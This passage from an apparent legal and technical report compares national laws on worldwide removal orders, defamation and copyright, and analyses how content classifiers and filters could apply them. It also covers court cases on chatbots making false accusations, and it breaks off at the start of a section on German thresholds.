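*Google v. CNIL* concerned the right of people in the EU to have certain results removed from searches for their name. Google removed these results from its European sites, such as google.fr, but left them on google.com. In 2015 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, ordered Google to remove them from every version of its search engine. Google offered to also hide them on its other sites, but only from people searching from the country where the person who requested the removal lived. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in 2016.

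The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that EU law did not require Google to remove search results worldwide under the right to be forgotten. Google had to remove them from its versions for all member states and, where necessary, take steps that prevented or seriously discouraged people in the EU from finding them through other versions. The court accepted that links visible abroad could harm someone in Europe, and that the EU could in principle legislate for worldwide removal. But many countries do not recognise this right, or they balance privacy and access to information differently, and EU legislators had not decided how to weigh the interests of readers outside the EU.

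The ruling did not bar national authorities from ordering worldwide removal after weighing those interests. But France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in 2020, finding that French law did not give the CNIL that power. Nine days after *Google v. CNIL*, the Court of Justice held in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* that EU law did not stop a national court from ordering the worldwide removal of defamatory posts, within the limits of international law.

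*Google v. Equustek* began when Equustek, a technology company in British Columbia, accused its distributor Datalink of relabelling Equustek's products and using its trade secrets to make a competing device. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from search results on google.ca, but Datalink moved its products to new pages, and most of its sales were to buyers outside Canada. A judge then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide.

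The Supreme Court of Canada upheld that order in 2017 by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that an order limited to Canada would not have stopped the harm. Google objected that the order might conflict with other countries' laws, but the majority found this theoretical and invited Google to return if it had evidence of a real conflict. The dissenters thought the order was effectively permanent and saw little evidence that it would work. They added that Google was not a party to the underlying dispute and that Equustek had other remedies.

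Later that year, a federal court in California relied on Section 230 to bar enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. Google cited this ruling when it asked a British Columbia court to lift the order, but the judge refused in 2018. American law allowed Google to show Datalink's websites but did not require it to, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law. By that reasoning, very few removal orders would truly conflict with another country's law, because countries seldom require a private company to display something.

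The main argument for worldwide removal is that people can get around a local block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. A ruined reputation can also follow someone abroad. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's contributors reply that most people do not use such tools, and that those who do tend to use them only occasionally. They recommend assessing the harm from circumvention case by case.

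The main argument against worldwide removal is that it lets a court in one country decide what people everywhere may read, although readers elsewhere have no voice in the case. In 2024 an Australian regulator tried to make X remove a video worldwide that showed a stabbing in a Sydney church. X had already blocked the video in Australia. A federal judge refused to extend a temporary order. He doubted that the reasonable steps required by Australian law included worldwide removal, and pointed to the obvious risk to relations between countries if they did.

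In 2019, the Delhi High Court ruled in a defamation case brought by the yoga teacher and businessman Baba Ramdev. It ordered platforms to remove copies of a video worldwide if they had been uploaded from India, and to block other copies only in India. Facebook appealed. Under this compromise, the uploader's connection with India matters, but identical files can be treated differently, and a classifier would need to know where each copy was uploaded.

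The Policy Network's guide suggests restricting content locally by default when it breaks a country's law, and removing it worldwide only in exceptional cases where countries largely agree. It classes defamation as illegal everywhere but under criteria that vary significantly, which suggests blocking it locally. The guide has no legal force, but its approach fits both Google cases fairly well. The Canadian majority stressed that Datalink's websites did not, on their face, raise free expression questions, and few countries would protect a business built on another company's trade secrets. California protects publication of the shopkeeper's conviction, so there is a much weaker case for removing it there based on Japanese law.

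### American resistance to foreign content rules

American law also limits the enforcement of foreign defamation judgments. Congress passed the SPEECH Act in 2010, after a Saudi businessman won an English libel judgment against the American author Rachel Ehrenfeld, whose book had sold 23 copies in England. Under the Act, American courts may enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or if the defendant would also have lost under American law. If the defendant is a platform, the judgment must also be consistent with Section 230.

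The SPEECH Act protects only assets in the United States, not a company's bank account in London, and it does not cover foreign copyright or data protection rulings. A small American forum with no foreign assets can rely on it far more than a company with offices in twenty countries.

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. He warned that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws or expected demands from foreign governments might be an unfair or deceptive practice under American law. He named the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. He was also concerned that companies might simplify compliance by applying one policy everywhere, as a single classifier with one definition does.

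The letter was a warning, and no court had endorsed its theory when he sent it. The theory is most plausible if a company promises American users one set of rules and quietly applies another. It is weaker against a company that openly adopts strict rules of its own, since the First Amendment protects many of a private platform's editorial choices. King & Spalding points out that in 2024 the US Supreme Court said Texas and Florida could not impose their own content preferences on private entities. A cautious company would still record the reason for each rule, so it can show whether it removed an American's post under its own terms or under a foreign law.

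Other American measures have targeted foreign officials and campaigners. The State Department announced visa restrictions in May 2025 for foreign officials who demand that American platforms adopt worldwide moderation policies. In December it barred five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act. The Treasury imposed sanctions in July 2025 on Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge who had ordered platforms to suspend accounts, and lifted them that December. These measures make it riskier for a company to apply foreign law to American users, though its duties under EU and Brazilian law remain the same.

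In August 2025 the American companies that run the forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that it could not enforce the Online Safety Act against them in the United States.

### A table of laws

This research can produce a table with a separate row for each combination of law and category, because a country may treat defamation and copyright differently. The deadline column should state which event starts the deadline. If it runs from upload, the platform needs automatic detection, but if it runs from a government notice, the platform mainly needs staff who can read and verify the notice at night. The reach column should give the territory where a removal normally applies and anything that can extend it. Each row also needs a date, since India's deadline and Brazil's trigger both changed within a year.

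These rows cover the regimes above, and a company would add one for every other law on its list.

| Law and category | Trigger | Deadline | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Section 230: defamation | Normally none, even after a complaint | None | Claims in American courts |
| EU, Digital Services Act: all illegal content | Knowledge, often from a sufficiently clear notice | "Expeditiously", with no fixed number of hours | Normally the member states where the content is illegal; a court order may go further |
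| UK, Online Safety Act: criminal content | Awareness of content that the company can reasonably infer is criminal | "Swiftly", with no fixed number of hours | Users in the UK |
| Brazil, 2025 ruling: defamation | A court order, or a notice about an identical copy of a post that a court has already found defamatory | For an order, whatever the court sets | Depends on the order |
| Brazil, 2025 ruling: most other unlawful posts | A notice | No fixed number of hours | Ask local counsel |
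| India, three-hour rule: unlawful content, including defamation | A court order or a notice from an authorised official | Three hours from receipt | Normally India; a court may order worldwide removal |

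## Turning defamation law into a labelling rule

To label a post for defamation, an annotator has to work out whom it accuses, what it accuses them of, whether the accusation is true and whether the law excuses it anyway. These questions are much the same in every country, but countries differ on which answers make the post unlawful and on who has the burden of proof.

### Six questions in five legal systems

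In the United States and in England and Wales, defamation is almost always a civil matter: the person the statement is about sues for damages or a court order to stop publication. Germany, Japan and India also treat it as a crime. Section 185 of the German Criminal Code punishes insults, section 186 punishes damaging factual claims that nobody can prove true, and section 187 punishes those the speaker knows are false. In the table, the claimant is the person who complains about the post and the publisher is whoever posted it.

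| Question | United States | England and Wales | Germany | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the post identify someone? | Required; companies count | Required; companies must show serious financial loss | Required; companies count | Required; companies count | Required; companies and some groups count |
| Is it fact or opinion? | Only factual claims, stated or implied | Both, but honest opinion with a stated basis is a defence | Both; opinion has more protection, but insult is a crime | Both; insult is a crime | Both, with exceptions for good-faith opinion on public conduct |
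| Is it true, and who must prove it? | Claimant must usually prove it false | Publisher must prove it true | Publisher must prove a damaging claim true | Publisher must prove it true, and truth alone is not enough | Publisher must prove it true; in a criminal case truth alone is not enough |
| Was the publisher at fault? | At least careless; for public figures, knew it was false or was reckless | Not required | Not required for an order to stop | Reasonable grounds for believing it excuse a false claim | For the crime, meant to harm the person's reputation or had reason to expect it |
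| Did it do harm? | Claimant must show harm, though courts sometimes presume it | Serious harm to reputation, actual or likely | Must be capable of damaging reputation | Must be capable of damaging reputation | Must lower the person in other people's eyes |
| Was it in the public interest? | Affects who must prove what | A defence if the publisher reasonably believed so | Can excuse an unproven claim after careful checks | Required before truth counts | Required before truth counts in a criminal case |

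The row on truth probably matters most. An American claimant who cannot prove that an accusation is false will usually lose, at least if the subject is of public concern. In England the Defamation Act 2013 puts the burden on the publisher to show that the accusation is substantially true. In Japan truth is a defence only if the subject is of public concern and the publisher acted mainly for the public's benefit. The Japanese Penal Code treats any crime that prosecutors have not yet charged as a matter of public concern, which helps people who expose fraud.

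The United States differs just as sharply from the others in requiring proof of fault. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), even a private person has had to show that the publisher was at least careless. Public officials and public figures have to meet the stricter test from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, misleadingly called "actual malice". In England, an honest and careful publisher can still lose unless it has a defence such as public interest.

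India's criminal defamation law is in section 356 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, which replaced the colonial-era penal code in July 2024. The section has ten exceptions, including one for true statements that need to be made for the public good and one for warnings given in good faith, which the code defines as with due care. Annotators working on Indian posts would need all ten in their guidelines, because the basic definition of the offence covers nearly any serious criticism.

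### One accusation of fraud

In an invented example, a customer posts: "Anna Keller of Keller Travel takes deposits for holidays she never books. She is a fraud." Keller loses most of her bookings because of the post. The next table shows the likely legal results for the customer. The wording of the post is the same in every row, and the rows differ only in facts that the post does not contain.

| What happened | United States | England and Wales | Germany | Japan | India |
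|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer can prove it and wants to warn others | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| The customer can prove it but posts purely for revenge | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Possibly a crime | Probably lawful |
| Neither side can prove anything, and the customer did not check | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Keller can prove it false, but the customer had checked carefully | Lawful | Depends on the public interest defence | Customer must stop, but probably escapes punishment | Probably lawful | Probably no crime, but Keller may win damages |
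| Keller is also the town's mayor, the story is false and the customer was careless | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The customer made it up | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

A classifier given only the text has to choose one label for all 30 cells. If it passes the post, it is wrong in England when the customer has no proof. If it flags the post, it suppresses an accurate warning in the first row, where other customers need it most. AILuminate's definition, which requires a statement to be "verifiably false", would pass the post in the third row everywhere, which matches only the American answer.

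Other changes to the facts would change more cells. If only three people had read the post and none of them had cancelled a booking, Keller would probably fail the English test of serious harm, whether or not the post was true. If the customer had left out the first sentence and written only "Anna Keller is a crook", American courts would probably treat it as loose abuse. A German or Japanese prosecutor could consider a charge of insult, and the English defence of honest opinion would be harder to use, because the post would no longer state any basis for the opinion.

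### What an annotator can get from the text

The text of a post shows which person or company it names, what it alleges and roughly how serious the allegation is. It usually shows whether the author asserts the allegation, denies it or asks about it. It does not show whether the allegation is true, what the author knew, how much checking the author did, how many people believed it or why the author posted it. A language model may identify a claimant as famous, but it is unlikely to detect that a travel agent is also the mayor.

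It is hard for a model to learn the distinction between fact and opinion from text. A recent judgment of the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), illustrates the difficulty. It concerned two publishers whom Google's AI-written search summaries had linked to scams. The first publisher asked the court to prohibit ten claims. The court considered each one individually and prohibited eight. Of those eight, it classified two as opinions, namely that the publisher was known for dubious practices and that it lured customers into subscription traps. The other six were factual claims, for example that the publisher billed people after telephone calls that never took place.

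The Munich court classed the subscription trap claim as an opinion because it was mainly evaluative, though many annotators would have called it a fact. The court still prohibited the claim because it had no factual basis. German courts don't always require one. In March, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in BGH (2026) that disparaging criticism can be lawful even if a press investigation found too little evidence to support it. The Munich judges distinguished that case because Google's summary gave untrue reasons for its opinion. Two posts that call a company dishonest can therefore get different labels if one gives no reason and the other gives a false one.

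The burden of proof can also vary within a single text. For claims that seriously damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had to show they were true. But the court did not consider it particularly damaging to say that a publisher worked with a certain debt collection company, so the publishers had to prove that claim false. They lost on it because they offered no evidence. They also lost on the tenth claim because it appeared in neither summary and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw.

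Omitting facts can also be unlawful. In *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag wegen Berichterstattung über angebliche Kontakte zu russischen Geheimdienstkreisen* (2026), Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) held that a broadcaster inviting viewers to draw a conclusion must not withhold essential facts that could change it. If Keller had refunded every deposit within a week and the customer had not mentioned it, the post might be unlawful in Germany even if every sentence about the deposits were accurate, and no classifier could detect the omission from the post alone.

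It makes sense to label individual claims instead of whole posts, and to keep the annotators' answers separate from the legal result. For each claim, the annotator would record the target, the allegation, whether the author asserts or denies it, and whether it is mainly fact or opinion. The annotator would record truth, fault, harm and public interest in separate fields, and could answer "unknown" for any of them. A short rule for each country would then turn the answers into a label. If a law changes, the developer can rewrite that country's rule without having annotators go through the posts again.

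When the truth of an accusation is unknown, the burden of proof determines who wins in court. Copying the English default, under which the publisher loses, into a filter would be a mistake because the filter would flag every unproven accusation, including much investigative journalism. A platform that has received no complaint or court order can also usually leave an unproven accusation up, even where the customer would lose in court.

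### Blocking "equivalent" content

Once a court has ruled on a statement, as in the Brazilian system, a platform only has to look for further copies. The difficulty is deciding how similar another statement must be to count as a copy.

The leading European case is *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019). A Facebook user had shared an article about the Austrian Green politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek and called her a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". The Austrian courts found the post unlawful, and the EU's Court of Justice had to decide what else they could order Facebook to remove. EU law prohibits general monitoring obligations, under which a host would have to check everything its users post. The Court of Justice held that a national court may still order a host to remove identical posts, whoever uploads them, and "equivalent" ones.

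A post is equivalent if its message is essentially unchanged and it contains the elements the order specifies, such as the name of the person concerned. Its wording must not differ so much that the host has to assess for itself whether the post is lawful. The court thought hosts could find such posts with automated tools. When the case returned to Austria, the Supreme Court (OGH) upheld the order against Facebook, finding it specific enough and the monitoring proportionate.

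This works well for copied insults, but what it requires is much less clear when users keep changing the content, as in *Künast v. Meta*. In 2015, Facebook users began to share a photograph of Renate Künast, a German Green politician, next to a sentence she never said: "Integration starts with you, as a German, learning Turkish". She reported several copies, which Meta deleted, but others remained online at different addresses, some with altered text or new captions.

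Künast sued in April 2021. A year later the Frankfurt regional court ordered Meta to pay her €10,000 and to find and remove every version of the meme without waiting for her to report each one. According to HateAid (2025), the organisation supporting her case, Meta argued that the technology to do this did not exist. The appeal court largely upheld the order in January 2024 but cancelled the payment. *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks' liability for memes* (Etteldorf, 2025) explains that the order covers content "identical and similar in essence" to the meme. Meta objected that this was too vague to implement and would lead it to remove lawful posts.

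The dispute is still undecided. On 27 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice suspended the case and referred questions on six points to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*. The most important question for anyone building a classifier is whether a platform may check similar posts by machine alone or must also have people examine them. Meta says that automated matching is not enough and that it would need moderators. Künast replied at the hearing that a private individual cannot hire 30 people to search the world for copies, according to Nicolaus (2026) in *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*.

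Both have a point. If an order covers only posts that software can match, users can escape it by rewording the lie. If it covers everything similar in essence, somebody has to judge whether a new version still makes the same false claim, but in 2019 the Court of Justice said hosts need not make independent assessments. The German judges also asked whether Meta is responsible for the posts under data protection law, a question that belongs to the topic of false personal data under the GDPR. In *EuGH* (2026), the law firm Loschelder considers it possible but by no means certain that the Court of Justice's December 2025 ruling against an online marketplace will apply to a social network.

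Until the EU court answers, German courts can continue to make broad orders. A Munich court held on appeal that under the Digital Services Act, too, a social media company may have to block future fake accounts that are identical to, or essentially the same as, those in an earlier complaint, even if the victim does not complain again (Gesetze Bayern, 2026).

### Why matching fails on paraphrases and denials

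Simple text matching can confuse the false Künast quotation with something she did say. The quotation seems to distort a remark she made on a television programme in 2010. After the author Thilo Sarrazin got another guest's surname wrong, Künast told him that integration starts with him, as a German, remembering the guest's name. In German, nine of the eleven words in the false quotation also appear in the genuine one, and the first eight are in the same order. A filter that flagged any sentence containing at least 80% of the false quotation's words would also flag her real remark.

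The same filter would miss an invented paraphrase such as "Künast verlangt Türkischkurse für alle Deutschen" (Künast demands Turkish courses for all Germans), which has no word in common with the false quotation. It is arguable whether the court order covers this paraphrase, since the paraphrase attributes a policy to her rather than specific words. Lowering the filter's threshold would catch more rewordings, but also more news reports about the case.

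A text filter can also wrongly flag denials. A fact-checker who writes that Künast never said Germans should learn Turkish may quote the false sentence in full, so the filter finds an exact match in a post that helps her. Embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, are better at matching paraphrases. But a sentence and its denial often lie close together too, because they share a subject and most of their words.

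In the Munich case, which involved a chatbot-like system, Google's summaries changed after the publishers complained. A later summary mentioned the same dubious company but warned readers not to confuse it with the publisher. A filter that blocked any text containing both names would have blocked this correction as well as the original error.

Under English law, somebody who repeats an accusation is generally liable as if they had made it, so adding "Keller denies this" to the customer's post would not make it lawful. An article that sets out the accusation in order to refute it is different, because courts read the text as a whole. The classifier therefore has to decide whether an ordinary reader would believe the accusation after reading the whole text. A language model that receives the post and the prohibited claim can attempt this, which is a strong reason to prefer it to word matching.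 It may be less helpful with memes, where the false claim can depend on how a caption and a photograph fit together.

To help the model, a platform could store each claim that a court has prohibited, along with the country, the date of the ruling, and a few examples of paraphrases, lawful reports and denials. The platform would have no such entry for the Keller post until she had won her case.

### When the chatbot makes the accusation

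Courts have begun to decide when a company is liable for a false accusation that its own AI system generates, and so far they disagree.

The Munich publishers' case began in January 2026, when a search for one publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the summary Google displays above its search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The overview opened by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised customers what to do. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different company, didn't mention the publishers.

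Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and should be liable only for obvious violations that somebody had reported. The court rejected this on 28 May 2026. It held that the overview was Google's own content, because Google's system had summarised and structured the results in its own words and had made claims found in none of the linked pages. The Digital Services Act's protection for hosts therefore did not apply. The court added that if Google were not responsible, the publishers could sue nobody, since the linked websites had never made the accusation.

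Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that the overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. They gave little weight to Google's interest in free expression because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it. By that reasoning, a chatbot's opinion has less protection in Germany than the same opinion in a user's post, and a classifier handling both would need a stricter rule for the chatbot.

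The order carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and the court refused to limit it to Germany because other EU countries recognise such judgments. It is an interim order from a court of first instance, and Google has said it will appeal, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Other German judges have been moving towards a similar view. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* mentions a September 2025 decision in which a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

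An American court had reached the opposite result a year before the Munich ruling, on a false accusation that was arguably worse. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was being sued for embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed his claim for several reasons, each sufficient by itself. No reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact, because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the journalist had good reason to doubt the answer and soon established that it was false. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it had acted with actual malice, the standard that applied to him as a public figure. He had also suffered no loss.

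Reading *Walters* as a general exemption for chatbots that carry a warning would be unwise, because only one person saw the answer and he didn't believe it. A false accusation shown without a warning to thousands of potential customers would make a much stronger case, even in Georgia.

*Starbuck v. Google* may test that. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. The ruling lets Starbuck try to prove his claims but does not settle whether Google is liable.

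One of Starbuck's theories is that Google deliberately biased its system against him, and his source is the chatbot itself. The judge called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. Calvert (2026) notes in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* that Starbuck is relying on this theory to prove actual malice. The chatbot's account seems to be weak evidence, because chatbots invent explanations of their own behaviour as readily as they invent other facts. Complaints that Google had received and ignored would be much better evidence of what it knew.

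### What an output filter would have to check

After the Munich ruling, a company serving German users would want to compare each damaging claim with its sources before showing the answer. The judges said Google could do this without contacting the websites. The filter would check whether a source makes the claim and whether that source is about the same person or company. This would have caught the error in the publishers' case, because the cited warning was about another firm.

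A matching source is not always enough. Google pointed to unhappy customers on review sites, and the court held that anonymous reviews did not prove the claims true. If the Keller post were the only source, a chatbot could repeat it accurately and the operator would still be unable to prove the accusation, as German law would require. A stricter filter could require a court judgment, an official record or a report from an established news organisation before allowing an accusation of crime, but it would also have blocked the customer's warning in the first row of the table, even though that warning was accurate. Attributing the claim ("one customer says") makes the answer more honest but would not necessarily protect the operator in Germany or England.

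Complaints need a separate mechanism. The publishers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and eight days later a search still produced a similar overview. The original text had disappeared by the time of the hearing, but the court saw no guarantee that the system would not generate it again. An operator would therefore want to keep a list of disputed claims and check new answers against it, as platforms do for equivalent posts. The Munich court left open whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, so relying on the list alone would be risky there.

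In the United States, *Walters* reduces the pressure to block every unsupported claim, while *Starbuck* suggests that operators shouldn't count on getting cases dismissed early. Visible warnings, a working complaints channel and records of model testing would help a company show that it had taken care. The same warnings may do little in a Munich court. Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, points out that Google could switch off its overviews in Germany, but a company whose whole product is a chatbot can't do that and might leave the country instead. Filtering accusations more strictly for German users would be less drastic.

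Little is known about how accurate such a filter would be. Nobody appears to have published a classifier's error rate on defamation measured against court decisions, and Meta's figures for Llama Guard 3 measure agreement with Meta's own definition. Google's statement to reporters that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews are accurate doesn't establish their accuracy on accusations, because a system can be right about train times and recipes almost every time but unreliable about who has committed fraud.

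Judgments like the one from Munich could provide better test data. The court considered ten claims by one publisher, set out the evidence on each, and gave reasons for prohibiting eight and allowing two. A developer could give a classifier the same text with and without the evidence, and compare its answers with the court's. If its answers matched the court's only when it had the evidence, the developer would know to spend money on retrieval rather than more training. But courts mostly see disputes that somebody thought worth suing over, so a test set made only of judgments would contain far too few of the ordinary complaints about builders and travel agents that a filter should leave alone.

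## Turning copyright law into a filter

Reproducing a text, song or image infringes copyright only if the work is still protected in the country concerned, the material comes from that work, and neither a licence nor a legal exception permits the use. Developers have built most copyright filters around matching because software is good at comparing files. A match doesn't show whether the copyright has expired or the use is permitted, and these conditions vary most between countries. Guard models that only classify whether an answer "may violate" someone's rights don't separate the three conditions.

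### When protection ends

Most countries, including France and China, count a book's copyright term from the author's death, and the term ends on 31 December of its last year. It lasts 70 years in the UK and the EU, and 100 years in Mexico. The United States also uses 70 years after death for most works created since 1978, but older published works are protected for up to 95 years from publication.

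George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* came out in June 1949, and Orwell died in January 1950. British copyright lasts until the end of the 70th year after the author's death, so it expired at the end of 2020, and anyone in the UK may now post the whole novel. American law in 1949 protected a book for 28 years, with a second term if the owner renewed the copyright, which Orwell's widow did in 1977. Congress extended the total to 75 years in 1976 and to 95 in 1998, so the novel stays protected in the United States until the end of 2044.

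A book can also become free to copy in the United States before it does in Britain. Agatha Christie published *The Murder at the Vicarage* in 1930 and died in 1976. Americans have been free to copy it since 1 January 2026, but British readers must wait until 2047. A filter that used American dates everywhere would therefore wrongly block Orwell and allow Christie's novel in London.

Dates of death and publication are not always enough to determine whether a book is still in copyright. William Faulkner, an American who died in 1962, published *As I Lay Dying* in 1930. British law generally protects a foreign author's foreign work for no longer than its home country does, so the novel is probably out of copyright in the UK. A British author's book with the same dates would be protected there until the end of 2032. Germany doesn't apply that limit to American works because of an 1892 treaty.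 For American books published before 1964, somebody may also have to check whether the owner renewed the copyright in time.

A single file can contain several works with different copyright terms. Beethoven's symphonies are out of copyright everywhere, but a recording of one made last year is not, and a new translation of an old novel has its own copyright. A developer therefore needs a record for each work, recording or translation in each country, including the date its status changes. Many changes fall on 1 January. US copyright in books published in 1931 expires on that date in 2027, and a classifier that learned the old status during training will keep flagging them.

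### How software recognises a copy

Content ID, YouTube's matching system, compares uploads with reference files that rights holders supply. Each rights holder chooses whether to block matching videos, collect advertising revenue from them or only track them, and can choose differently for each country.

Audio fingerprinting, the technique behind such systems, typically starts by cutting the reference recording into short overlapping slices. For each slice, the software measures how strong the sound is at different frequencies, converts the most prominent features into a short code, and stores the code with its time in the recording. It then does the same with the upload and looks for matching codes. A few codes will match by chance, but a real copy produces many matches with the same time difference between the upload and the recording. If seconds 3, 4 and 5 of the upload match seconds 63,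 64 and 65 of the recording, the uploader has probably used a passage starting about a minute in. The system reports a match when enough codes share the same time difference. Compression and background noise have little effect because the strongest features usually survive them.

Two performances of the same piece are much harder to distinguish, since both orchestras play the same notes. In 2018 the German music professor Ulrich Kaiser tested YouTube with recordings that nobody owned. TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* reported that the system placed copyright claims on performances of Beethoven, Wagner and other long-dead composers.

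A simple way to compare texts is to check how many n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, they share. *A Tale of Two Cities*, which is out of copyright everywhere, opens with "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times". Those 12 words contain ten three-word sequences, such as "it was the" and "was the best". If someone changes "times" to "days" in both places, six of the ten sequences still match. A filter that flags any text that shares at least half its sequences with the original would catch the edited version, but one that requires eight matching words in a row would miss it, because the longest matching run is five words.

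Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SHIELD*, used n-grams to detect when a chatbot is about to recite a protected book. For each book c, their software learns how often each word follows the n − 1 words before it. It scores a passage T by multiplying these probabilities:

P(T | c) = ∏ P_c(wᵢ | wᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

If a passage longer than a set minimum scores above a threshold θ, the software treats it as coming from that book. In Dickens's opening sentence, "it was the" occurs ten times, and "best" and "worst" each follow it once. A model with n = 4 that had learned only this sentence would give each of those words a probability of 1/10. The three preceding words determine every other word in the line, so the rest of the line after the first "it was the" scores 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/100. The version with "days" scores zero because "days" never follows "the best of" in Dickens. A larger n makes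 false matches less likely but makes the filter easier to evade with small edits.

None of these methods recognises a translation, or a novel that retells another writer's plot in new words, though both can infringe. The methods also can't show who copied from whom, or whether the person who supplied the reference file owns any rights in it.

### Fair use and the European list

American copyright law has one open-ended exception, fair use. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the original. No number of words or seconds is always safe to copy. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that even a commercial parody of a pop song could be fair use, and sent the case back for further findings on market harm.

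The EU instead has a closed list of exceptions, each with its own conditions.

| Exception | Main conditions | What a match leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US fair use | A court weighs purpose, type of work, amount taken and market effect | Lost sales or licence fees, and whether the use has a new purpose |
| EU quotation | A purpose such as criticism or review, a lawfully published original, the source named where possible, and no more than the purpose requires | The point the user is making, and how much of the original it needs |
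| EU parody | Evokes the original, differs noticeably from it, and is humorous or mocking | Whether it is a joke |
| EU pastiche | Evokes the original, differs noticeably from it, and engages with it in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue | Whether there is a dialogue |

The definition of pastiche comes from a dispute over about two seconds of music. In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham looped a rhythm sequence from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk, in the song "Nur mir". Kraftwerk's founders sued. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that even a very short sample can infringe a record producer's rights unless the sampler has changed it so much that listeners can't recognise it. Germany introduced an exception for pastiche in 2021, and its courts then had to decide whether the exception covered "Nur mir".

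The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the pastiche exception on 14 April 2026 and summarised the ruling in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026). Pastiche can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement with the original. It does not cover hidden imitation, plagiarism or every creative reuse. The court did not require proof that the user intended a pastiche. It is enough that someone who knows the original would recognise it as one. The parody case of 2014 had left the relationship between the parody and pastiche exceptions unclear. The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) notes that the court's adviser in that case saw no need to distinguish them.

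The new test does not depend on intention, which no classifier could observe, and a language model that knows both songs might even attempt it. But the judges left the German courts to apply the test, and the case shows how fine the distinction is. IPPT's *CJEU* (2026) notes that the Hamburg appeal court considered "Nur mir" neither a stylistic imitation nor humorous, but found that it engaged artistically with the Kraftwerk sequence by moving it into another genre. Fingerprint matching would give the same result for a lawful two-second loop as for an unlawful one, so neither ignoring all matches under three seconds nor blocking them all would follow EU law.

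In practice, whoever configures the filter decides what happens to these cases. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) argues that automated enforcement replaces public rules with choices made by platforms and rights holders. American law limits this slightly. In a case about a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that a copyright owner must consider fair use before demanding removal. But the owner needs only an honest belief that the use was unfair, even if that belief is wrong.

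### Poland's challenge to upload filters

American law does not require platforms to filter uploads for copyright infringement. In the EU, Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for users' infringing uploads unless they have made their best efforts to obtain licences and to block works that rights holders have identified. They must also remove infringing uploads when notified and try to prevent their return.

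Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down the duties in Article 17 to block content in advance. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court agreed that platforms receiving huge numbers of uploads can comply only by using automatic recognition tools, and that checking posts before publication restricts users' freedom of expression. It nevertheless upheld Article 17 because it read the article as placing strict limits on the filters.

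The directive requires platforms only to make best efforts to block infringements, but it requires them to keep lawful uploads available. The court said that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content, and so might block lawful posts, would violate freedom of expression. Platforms have to act only on works for which rights holders have supplied the relevant information. As in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, they can't be required to block an upload if they would have to assess its lawfulness themselves. In such cases, the rights holder may have to send a notice first. Users must have a complaints procedure in which people, not just software, review decisions to block uploads.

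This reasoning supports automatically blocking a complete film, but not every video in which a critic talks over ten seconds of it. The court didn't say how many mistakes a filter may make, so a developer can't take a threshold directly from the ruling.

### Germany's thresholds

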